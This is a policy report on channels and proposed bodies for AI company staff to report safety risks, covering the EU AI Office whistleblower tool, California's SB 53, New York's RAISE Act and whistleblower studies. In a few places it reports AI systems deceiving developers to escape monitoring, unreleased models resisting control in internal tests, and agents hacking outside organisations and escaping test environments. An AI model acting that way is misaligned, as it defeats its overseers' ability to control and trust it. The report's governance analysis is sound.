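# An Independent Body to Receive Risk Reports from AI Company Staff: Proposals, Precedents and Design Choices

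## Background: why AI company staff report risks and why the recipient matters

People who work for AI companies sometimes learn of dangers that nobody outside the company knows about. An insider risk report is a report of such a danger by a current or former worker, a contractor or an outside tester who learned of it through their work at the company. A receiving body is an organisation outside the company that takes these reports. Aviation, nuclear power and finance already have such bodies. Researchers, lawmakers and company employees have proposed a dedicated one for AI that would be independent, able to keep information confidential and qualified to assess technical claims.

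The proposals mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a model's release, outsiders get most of their information about it from its developer. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. They say a developer knows how it trained a model, how the model did in safety tests, which accidents nearly happened, and where its safety procedures failed or staff never adopted them.

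The deficit is largest for models that a company uses but has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on this practice, called internal deployment, pointed to evidence that frontier developers use models internally, sometimes long before the public sees them, and found no governance of that use. In late November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), in which more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Nobody outside the companies can check these accounts or the companies' replies against the test results.

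AI company staff can see which tests the company ran, which it skipped and what it left out of the published account. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that at least 27 were insiders. The sample comes from lists of famous cases, so it may not represent whistleblowers in general, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also reports a majority of insiders, at 62%.

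### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described the exit agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, she wrote that the agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this equity was worth nearly $2 million for Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused.

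OpenAI backed down within a week. In a memo that NBC Los Angeles reproduced in part, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" their vested units. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known of the equity provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported on leaked documents that suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms.

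On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn* argues that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them and no duty to tell civil society. While government oversight is lacking, it argues, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help because it covers illegal activity, and many of the risks they fear "are not yet regulated".

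The signatories asked companies to make four commitments. The first two were not to enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to support a culture in which staff can criticise openly. The third was to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to contact the board, regulators and a receiving body, described as "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential risk information after other routes have failed. (Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, harassment, loss of pay or shares, and any other penalty for making a report.) The signatories accepted that once an adequate process exists, staff should try it before going public, so a company that fears leaks has its own reason to want an effective receiving body.

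Whistleblower statutes bar employers from punishing staff for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. For private-sector workers, that protection usually depends on a breach of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company may break no law when it releases a model without following its own safety policy. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider a worse case. An internal evaluation shows that users can persuade a new model to plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own employees think are flimsy, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold write that a prosecutor might prosecute the company successfully after a disaster, but that whether the conduct is illegal remains highly uncertain, and an employee fired for telling a government agency might have no remedy.

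Bullock and Arnold also recognize that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. The choice of recipient therefore matters, because a body with a duty of secrecy can safely hold material that competitors should not see. Lawmakers have narrowed the legal gap in places since 2024, though Sayidali and colleagues judged in August 2026 that many of the most serious risks were not yet illegal.

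Better laws would not remove every reason staff have to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on groups that act dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that a model launch or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Staff may also worry that a written warning will later be used as proof of the company's negligence. Dismissals add to their unease. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, though the company denied that the dismissal was connected to the objection.

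### How insider risk reports differ from other reports

AI companies usually report their own incidents because a law requires it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what triggers these legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which mostly means harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither law lists a badly run safety test as a reportable incident. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers also share test results and near misses (harms that almost occurred), but such a report would still contain only what the developer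 chose to include.

Users and independent researchers report flaws in products they can reach. Some AI companies pay for such reports through bug bounty programmes, and a few civil society groups collect a wider range of incidents, although *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) found no mechanism that commits industry or government to respond. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But outsiders cannot report on a model that only the company's staff can access, or on a test the company never published.

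A leak to the press and an insider risk report can draw on the same knowledge, but their recipients can do different things with it. Journalists can bring quick public pressure, as OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements showed, but that case involved a contract that took away people's shares, which any reader could understand. Judging whether a safety test was adequate requires the test records and the expertise to read them, and a newspaper cannot compel a company to produce those records. Publication may also spread details that help attackers or competitors, and it does not reliably hide the source. Four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, all through leaks, and two of them lost it.

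Reports to a receiving body can be confidential or anonymous. The receiving body knows who wrote a confidential report but keeps the name from everyone else, while even the receiving body does not know who wrote an anonymous one. Anonymity protects the author if someone steals the body's files or a court demands them, but it makes the report harder to check. In 2009, one hospital anaesthesia department opened an anonymous website for near misses, where staff described an event and ticked its likely causes. *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* notes that nobody could verify those causes afterwards. A receiving body that knows the author can ask follow-up questions, confirm that the author was in a position to know, and step in if the employer retaliates, but the author has to trust it. Beri and Baker suggest a middle course in which a lawyer submits the report for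 an unnamed client.

### The jobs of a receiving body

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient of developers' safety information needs: security good enough for highly sensitive material, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. A body that takes insider risk reports needs much the same, but how much of each depends on its job. There are five candidates:

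- Advise the reporter, often before any report exists, on whether the concern is serious, what they may lawfully disclose and to whom. Beri and Baker recommend a unit for this, because breaches of AI rules may be hard to recognise and people in this position are often under great stress.
- Collect lessons for the industry by comparing many reports and publishing what they have in common, after de-identification, the removal of every detail that could reveal an author. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for near misses in AI.
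- Investigate, which means obtaining documents, questioning people and deciding whether the report is true.
- Punish, through fines, orders or prosecution.
- Protect the reporter by hiding their identity and acting against retaliation. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered some.

Few organisations combine advice, psychological support, prevention, and the investigation of both wrongdoing and retaliation. *The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority in an international perspective* (Loyens and Vandekerckhove, 2018) compared the Netherlands with ten other countries and found that only the Dutch had a single government-funded agency that did all of this for workers in both the public and the private sector. The agency's investigators can demand documents from an employer, but their investigations end with findings and recommendations. The agency does not impose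 penalties or rule on liability.

The best-known reason to separate receiving reports from punishing people is that fear of punishment discourages reporting. An engineer who disables a safeguard by mistake and notices an hour later may well keep quiet if the body that receives the report can also penalise them, and other developers then lose the chance to learn from the mistake. Nurses in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* described this fear, and the study cites earlier research in which 76.5% of hospital nurses had not reported near misses. Fear was only one of their reasons. Some did not recognise near misses or found the reporting system confusing, and others doubted that a report would change anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction for AI incidents, suggesting that confidential reporting, as in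 aviation, could make companies less hesitant to share lessons, while accountability will probably require some government intervention.

The case for putting learning before blame is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* examines "safe spaces", inquiries that withhold some of what staff tell them so that staff will speak freely. It cites reviews that found little evidence that incident reporting systems had made patients safer. Because safe spaces withhold information, people harmed by an error may also never learn the whole truth. A body without power to act can also deter people from reporting. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on the report. That doubt probably deters people most when they want to report a manager's decision, while fear of punishment deters them most when they want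 to report their own mistake.

Advice and investigation also conflict. People who are still deciding whether to report need to be able to talk without triggering an inquiry. The *Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act* therefore gives the agency separate advisory and investigation departments. Advisers may pass on what they hear only if the person has stated in writing that they do not object, and an adviser on a case may not investigate it later. Protection and investigation are harder to reconcile with such rules, because an investigator who asks a company for a particular log reveals that somebody has mentioned it.

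### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer announces that its new model has passed the company's cyber-risk test, which measures whether the model can break into computer systems without help. One of the testers knows that managers, short of time, halved the usual number of attempts. With fewer attempts, the test is more likely to miss something the model can do only occasionally. If the model completes a dangerous task one time in twenty, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 64% in twenty attempts and about 40% in ten. The announcement is accurate but omits the change. The model is already in use inside the company, where it writes and runs code, and no law clearly forbids any of this. The tester does not know whether the full test would have given a different result. They have signed a confidentiality agreement, own shares in the company, and ran some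 of the shortened tests themselves.

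## Where AI company staff can report today

AI company staff can already report dangers to several organisations outside their company. In November 2025 the European Union opened the first public channel built for them. California's attorney general takes reports from some of them under SB 53, which also requires the largest developers to run their own anonymous channels. New York's frontier AI law doesn't create a channel for staff, and no US federal agency is responsible for receiving reports about dangerous AI. Private organisations offer advice, lawyers and money, but companies can ignore these organisations' questions.

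### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office runs the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an online form with a secure inbox. The Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the tool as the first AI whistleblowing channel anywhere. AIWI is a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies. It is not a neutral source on the tool because it advised the Office on the channel's policies.

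Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models may use the tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers. People who work outside the EU, such as an engineer in San Francisco, may also use it. Reports need not allege a breach of the AI Act, because the Office also invites information about "activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", a broader category than most whistleblower laws cover.

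According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They can return to the inbox to answer the Office's questions and follow the progress of their report. Anonymity therefore doesn't prevent follow-up, but it still makes it hard for the Office to confirm that the author was in a position to know.

Three staff members receive all the reports and need the author's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. The Office also encrypts the reports and restricts internal access to them. Its two other reporting routes are less private. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the general complaints tool and the channel for companies that build on someone else's model both require a name. A company named in a complaint through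 the second channel can see the file when it defends itself. The whistleblower tool is therefore the better choice for an outside tester who can choose between routes.

The Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and telling the person who reported within fourteen working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It has also committed to giving feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are close to those in the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. AIWI points out that the Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily.

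Ganz and Koch argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that such deadlines counter the main deterrent to reporting, the belief that nobody will act. But a company could release the model in question well before the three months are up.

The Office also advises people on the process and whether its channel is the right one, and passes reports outside its powers to national authorities. It therefore both advises and investigates, two jobs that the Dutch agency keeps separate.

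#### Legal protection since August 2026

For the tool's first eight months, the Office's promise of secrecy was the main safeguard for anyone reporting a breach of the AI Act, though some people already had legal protection because their reports also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 87 AI Act*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to all reports of breaches of the Act. That protection took effect on 2 August 2026, according to a workplace compliance guide from FaceUp, which sells whistleblowing software.

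The EU Whistleblower Directive has two gaps that matter for AI. It works through national laws, and a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu cautions that some member states may be late in applying it to the AI Act. It protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU AI Office's reporting tool, but EU law doesn't protect them from retaliation by an American employer, so they have to rely on the Office to keep the report secret.

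#### What the Commission can do with a report

Until 2 August 2026, the Office could receive a report but could not formally investigate a provider of general-purpose models or fine it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Office gained that day. The Commission can now request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If an insider reports that a company cut a test short, the Office can request the test records and rerun the test itself.

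The Office soon began using these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, received extra questions about their additional duties under the Act, such as evaluating their models and reducing the risks they find.

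It is less clear how far the Act covers a company's own testing, which insiders know most about. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers, and that formal investigations could open that month. If the Commission concludes that the Act does not cover models that escape from testing, it will also have less power to act on insider reports about unreleased models.

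Staff numbers also limit the Office. It had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

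The tool's official page does not show how many reports the Office has received, how many it has investigated or how quickly it has replied. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities regularly publish these figures. Until the Office does, outsiders can judge the channel only by its rules. AIWI thinks the rules are promising, but it wrote at the launch that it could not verify the protections in practice and that the Office had not yet proved it could enforce the Act.

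### California's three channels

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, directs information about dangerous AI to the state attorney general, the company itself and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

#### The attorney general

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only from "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general or to a federal authority. Under California's older whistleblower statute, any employee can report illegal conduct to a government agency. SB 53 added to what they can report by making it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or fail to follow its own published safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million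 per violation.

California's attorney general has much weaker duties to people who report than the AI Office has taken on. California already had a whistleblower hotline, and the attorney general must refer its calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. But the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI also found that neither this channel nor the one at the Office of Emergency Services has to offer anonymity or confidentiality. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not stop officials from passing an employee's name to someone else.

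Even the list of recipients is uncertain. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the statute does not specify which federal agencies may take reports or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and it is unclear whether "attorney general" means California's or the U.S. attorney general. Someone who reports to the wrong recipient could lose the law's protection.

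The first official account of how staff use the channel should come in 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the attorney general must report annually from 1 January 2027. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires this annual report, which goes to the Legislature and the governor, to cover the reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise the employees' confidentiality, trade secrets or public safety. It may also miss warnings from everyone else, because the requirement concerns only covered employees.

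#### The company's own anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026.

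The company must update the employee every month on what it has done. Every quarter it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors therefore hear about concerns that managers might prefer to keep to themselves, and employees get the company's answer early enough to report outside the company if it is inadequate.

However, the law does not define "reasonable". A company could assign the channel to its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom staff may later want to report. The Institute for Law & AI also thinks companies could often identify the author of an anonymous report, especially if few people may use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. An internal channel is much better suited to concerns the company would want to fix than to complaints about senior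 management.

#### The Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports from the companies themselves. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large frontier developers must also send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

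SB 53 does not let covered employees report a catastrophic risk to this office, though the older statute lets any employee report a breach of the law there. The company's account of a danger and an employee's account of the same danger can therefore go to different agencies. An employee's report is most useful when somebody can compare it with what the company has told the government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, so officials can compare the two accounts if they choose.

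The office was not fully set up when the law began to apply to companies. Gray and Noveroske, lawyers who wrote about the new duties, found that it had no official reporting system yet, only interim contact details. It also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of incidents with identifying details removed.

#### The dispute over who is covered

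An earlier version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors of large developers and sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law leaves contractors out. Lawmakers also narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and tightening several definitions, among other changes the committee lists.

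Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, compared the law unfavourably with the EU's tool on the day that tool opened. Its *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argued that channels for AI must be comprehensive, accessible, anonymous and staffed by people who understand the technology, and that SB 53 falls short.

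The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limits on who is covered, but it grants that people who work on safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. That is a reason to cover a narrow group, but it does not justify leaving out contractors, because frontier developers often hire them to evaluate safety and to attack models in search of weaknesses. The law also leaves out the staff of outside evaluation companies, who may know more about a particular test than most of the developer's own employees.

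### New York and the United Kingdom

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the final version does not itself protect insiders who report safety concerns. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported such concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that removed these protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also says they were removed, but at an earlier stage.

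The amended act creates a new AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can pass reports to the attorney general. Large developers must also send it summaries of their internal risk assessments and pay a fee towards its costs.

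An agency like this could fairly easily take insider reports too. It will already hold the companies' own reports, and it has broad power to write rules, including on "additional reporting or publication requirements". For now, New York workers must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is in some respects broader than California's, since it covers contractors and reports of serious danger to the public, but it does not specify which office has the expertise to judge an AI worker's report.

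UK law lists "prescribed persons", outside bodies that can each receive protected disclosures from workers on particular subjects. The Information Commissioner, for example, takes reports about data protection. A worker at an AI company who has doubts about a safety test has to check whether any listed body covers that subject.

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies take reports about the laws they already enforce, so an AI worker has to present the danger as a breach of one of those laws. The SEC is the clearest option. AIWI advises that staff may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. In some cases that protection could also cover an American who reports to the EU's AI Office, but this requires a separate procedure with the SEC, and AIWI urges people to see a lawyer first.

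Reporting to the SEC works better for some dangers than for others. If a company falsely tells investors that its model passed every safety test, the SEC has an obvious interest. If the company says nothing to investors about a badly run test, the worker has to argue that the silence misled them. In either case, the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it could settle whether they were misled without anyone finding out whether the model is dangerous.

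The Institute for Law & AI concluded that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 describes. SB 53 protects a Californian who reports such a risk to a "federal authority", but no federal authority has to act on the report. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more AI workers from retaliation, but their reports would still need a recipient competent to handle them. In a 2025 AIWI survey, an employee of a frontier company said that a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if people could be certain that using it was authorised and appropriate.

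### Private advice and legal help

Private organisations can help before a worker has decided to report anything. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, where insiders can ask independent experts questions without giving their names. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together, and the conversation takes place on a secure platform. Insiders are supposed to ask about their concern without revealing confidential information, for example by asking whether a certain way of testing a model is standard practice.

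That restriction protects the worker, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include private organisations, and a worker who sent one a confidential test record could be breaking their contract without the law's protection. But it also limits what an expert can tell the worker, since judging whether a test was adequate may require details that the worker is not free to share.

AIWI also keeps a directory of lawyers who take AI cases, often without charge, and offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. Both can matter a great deal to someone whose employer has far more money than they do and whose savings are largely in the company's shares. A lawyer can work out which authority covers the concern and prepare a report that stays within the law. None of these services can inspect a model, make a company hand over records or order anyone to delay a release. A concern that turns out to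 be serious still has to go to an authority with those powers.

### Choosing between the channels

Suppose the tester in the invented case works in California. Testing for cyber risk is their job, so SB 53 probably covers them, but they may struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger when nobody knows how the full test would have ended. They would have a stronger case if the company is a large frontier developer and its published safety framework promises the usual number of attempts, because the shortened test would then be a breach that they can report to the attorney general. The AI Office would accept a report even if the framework made no such promise, and it might be able to demand the test records. However, the tester would have no EU protection, and the Act may not cover a model that the company uses only internally. An expert on Third Opinion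 could explain how much halving the number of attempts matters in general.

The table compares the main channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who receives the report | What the recipient must or can do | Published figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | Anyone with a professional link to a provider, in any country | Three AI Office staff | Reply by set deadlines; can demand documents, evaluate models and fine | None on the tool's official page |
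| California attorney general | Covered employees for catastrophic risk; any employee for breaches of law | Attorney general's office | Refer hotline calls; can seek penalties for breaches | First annual report due from January 2027 |
| California internal channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Someone the company chooses | Update the employee monthly and directors quarterly | Officers and directors see the reports |
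| California Office of Emergency Services | Mainly companies; any employee for breaches of law | State emergency officials | Collect incident reports; no clear power to order changes | First annual summary due from January 2027 |
| New York's AI office | Companies, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Collect incident reports and risk summaries; can write further rules | Not yet operating under the act |
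| SEC | Anyone with evidence that a company misled investors | SEC staff | Can act on breaches of securities law | Figures for all industries, not AI alone |
| Third Opinion | AI company insiders with a question | Independent experts | Advise; cannot compel answers | None in Ganz and Koch |

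## Proposals for a dedicated body

Most of the reporting channels open to AI company staff belong to agencies that mainly do other work, and the private services that specialise in AI cannot compel a company to respond. Since 2024, employees, researchers and members of Congress have proposed bodies that might do better. Their designs fall into four types: an advice line, a system for the industry to learn from reports, a regulator that investigates, and an enforcement office that pays people whose reports lead to penalties.

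The proposals are far more detailed about how to attract reports than about what to do with them.

### The request in the Right to Warn letter

The 2024 Right to Warn letter asked for an independent expert organisation to receive reports alongside the board and regulators, but did not choose among these models. A board can stop a launch and a regulator can enforce the law, but neither necessarily knows enough to judge whether a safety test was adequate. The independent organisation would presumably make that judgement.

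The letter leaves the rest of the design open, including who would choose and pay the organisation, whether it could see a company's records, and whether it would pass its opinion to the board and the regulator. These gaps are serious because the letter is only a request to companies. A company that agreed could pick a friendly organisation or end the arrangement later, and one that refused would face no penalty. Because the reports would be anonymous, experts without access to the company's records would have very little to check them against.

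### An advice line

In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline in *MIT Technology Review*. Employees could discuss a worry with neutral experts, even if they had no evidence of wrongdoing and weren't sure that anything was wrong. The experts would give advice, and the caller would decide what to do next.

It makes sense to start this early because an employee may have to work out, before anyone has released or used a system, whether it counts as high-risk under the rules. Beri and Baker give this example, and few people could answer that question alone. Many would also be unwell from stress while trying. In an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, which Beri and Baker cite, half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

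A hotline could also reduce the number of weak reports a regulator receives. An expert might explain to a caller that the practice they found alarming is normal, or that the company has already disclosed it in its published documents.

The hotline's main weakness is that nobody with the power to act hears about the danger unless the caller also reports it. Suppose five employees of one company call within a month about the same model. The hotline's experts then know something that no regulator knows, and they need a rule about whether they may act on it. Letting them act would mean that callers could no longer treat the conversation as private, but forbidding it could force the hotline to withhold a pattern that points to a real emergency. One possible rule would let the experts ask each caller for permission to pass on a general warning, though callers would have to trust that the warning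 could not identify them.

AIWI's Third Opinion service already does much of what Frazier described. Confidentiality agreements limit that service and would limit an advice line in the same way. A publicly backed hotline would improve on Third Opinion mainly if a law allowed callers to share confidential details.

Beri and Baker would put the advisers inside a government whistleblower office. This would make it easier to hand over cases, but it would also place advisers beside the officials who open investigations. The Dutch agency needed legal barriers between its departments to make that arrangement tolerable.

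### A learning system

None of the main proposals is for a learning system alone. The closest comes from the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock and Arnold (2025) made it in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft of what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended a secure, government-run hotline or office for reports from AI whistleblowers, with procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on the disclosures.

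They suggested that procedures for handling warnings might matter even more than protecting staff from retaliation. They expected that, without such procedures, officials would have no clear chain of command for handling a warning or getting it to decision-makers, so critical information could reach the government and still go unused. They also argued that, because nobody knows which risks future AI systems will bring, the state gains by building the capacity to take in new information before that capacity is needed.

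Bullock and Arnold argued that everyone involved would benefit:

- Companies would know that the state was handling their sensitive information securely, with less risk that trade secrets would reach competitors.
- Staff would have more assurance that somebody would use their information, which would help to justify the personal risk of reporting.
- The state could respond to dangers sooner, revise its decisions as evidence came in, share information with partners and enforce the law.

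The argument about companies is the most open to dispute. A company gains if the employee would otherwise have gone to a journalist, but much less if the employee would otherwise have kept quiet, because the office then brings scrutiny the company would have escaped. A company's view of such an office will therefore depend on how likely it thinks leaks are. After the events of 2024 and the anonymous accounts in Axios in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to think leaks are fairly likely.

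Bullock and Arnold also advised the working group against protecting only reports of company policy breaches. Under such a rule, a company could reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies. They preferred a test based on how serious and how likely the danger is, as in several existing laws. A receiving body that applied this test at intake could accept a report about a danger that no rule covers.

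Bullock and Arnold did not choose between a hotline and an office, name a host agency or propose a power to demand records. California's later law, SB 53, names the attorney general as a recipient of reports but does not set out the procedures they stressed.

A full learning system would also have to compare reports across companies and publish the findings. There are so few frontier developers that the findings could reveal where a report came from. A lesson about a shortened cyber-risk test, for example, might fit only one recent model, and its developer could work out which team the report came from. The lessons may have to stay general or be withheld until the details no longer identify anyone. By then, other developers may have made the same mistake.

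### An enforcement office with rewards

Beri and Baker made the most detailed proposal for a body that would help punish companies. They define a whistleblower programme as a central, industry-wide office that receives, processes and investigates tips, and offers payment or protection to the people who provide them. They base their proposal on the programmes of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. An AI version could take reports of breaches of domestic AI rules, smuggling of AI chips in defiance of export controls, or a country's violation of an international agreement.

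#### How they studied whistleblowers

To find out what leads people to report, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. They used Wikipedia only to find names. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the report and the likely motives.

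They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. The lower figure is the share if the factor was absent in every unclear case, and the upper figure is the share if it was present in all of them. For example, doubt that anyone would act on a report was present in 12 cases, absent in 5 and unclear in 13, so the share is between 40% (12 of 30) and 83% (25 of 30). Among the 17 clear cases, it was 71%.

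| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
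| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Were complicit in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |

Because staff often report a concern inside the company before taking it outside, many of the people who contact a receiving body will already have told a manager and found the answer unsatisfactory. The body should ask what they said and what the company replied, since that exchange may show whether the company knew of the danger. An earlier British study that Beri and Baker cite found the same shift towards outside recipients, so it is probably not an accident of their sample.

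Between a fifth and a third of these people had taken part in what they reported, so an office that treated every participant as a suspect would lose some of its best-informed witnesses.

Reports about AI may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was soon enough to be useful because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A frontier developer can train, use and replace a model in less time than that.

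#### What the sample cannot show

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased because it contains only people whose reports succeeded. Failed reports and decisions to keep quiet seldom become public. Everyone in the sample who feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act still made a report. The figures therefore show which obstacles successful whistleblowers faced, but not which obstacle stops the most people from reporting.

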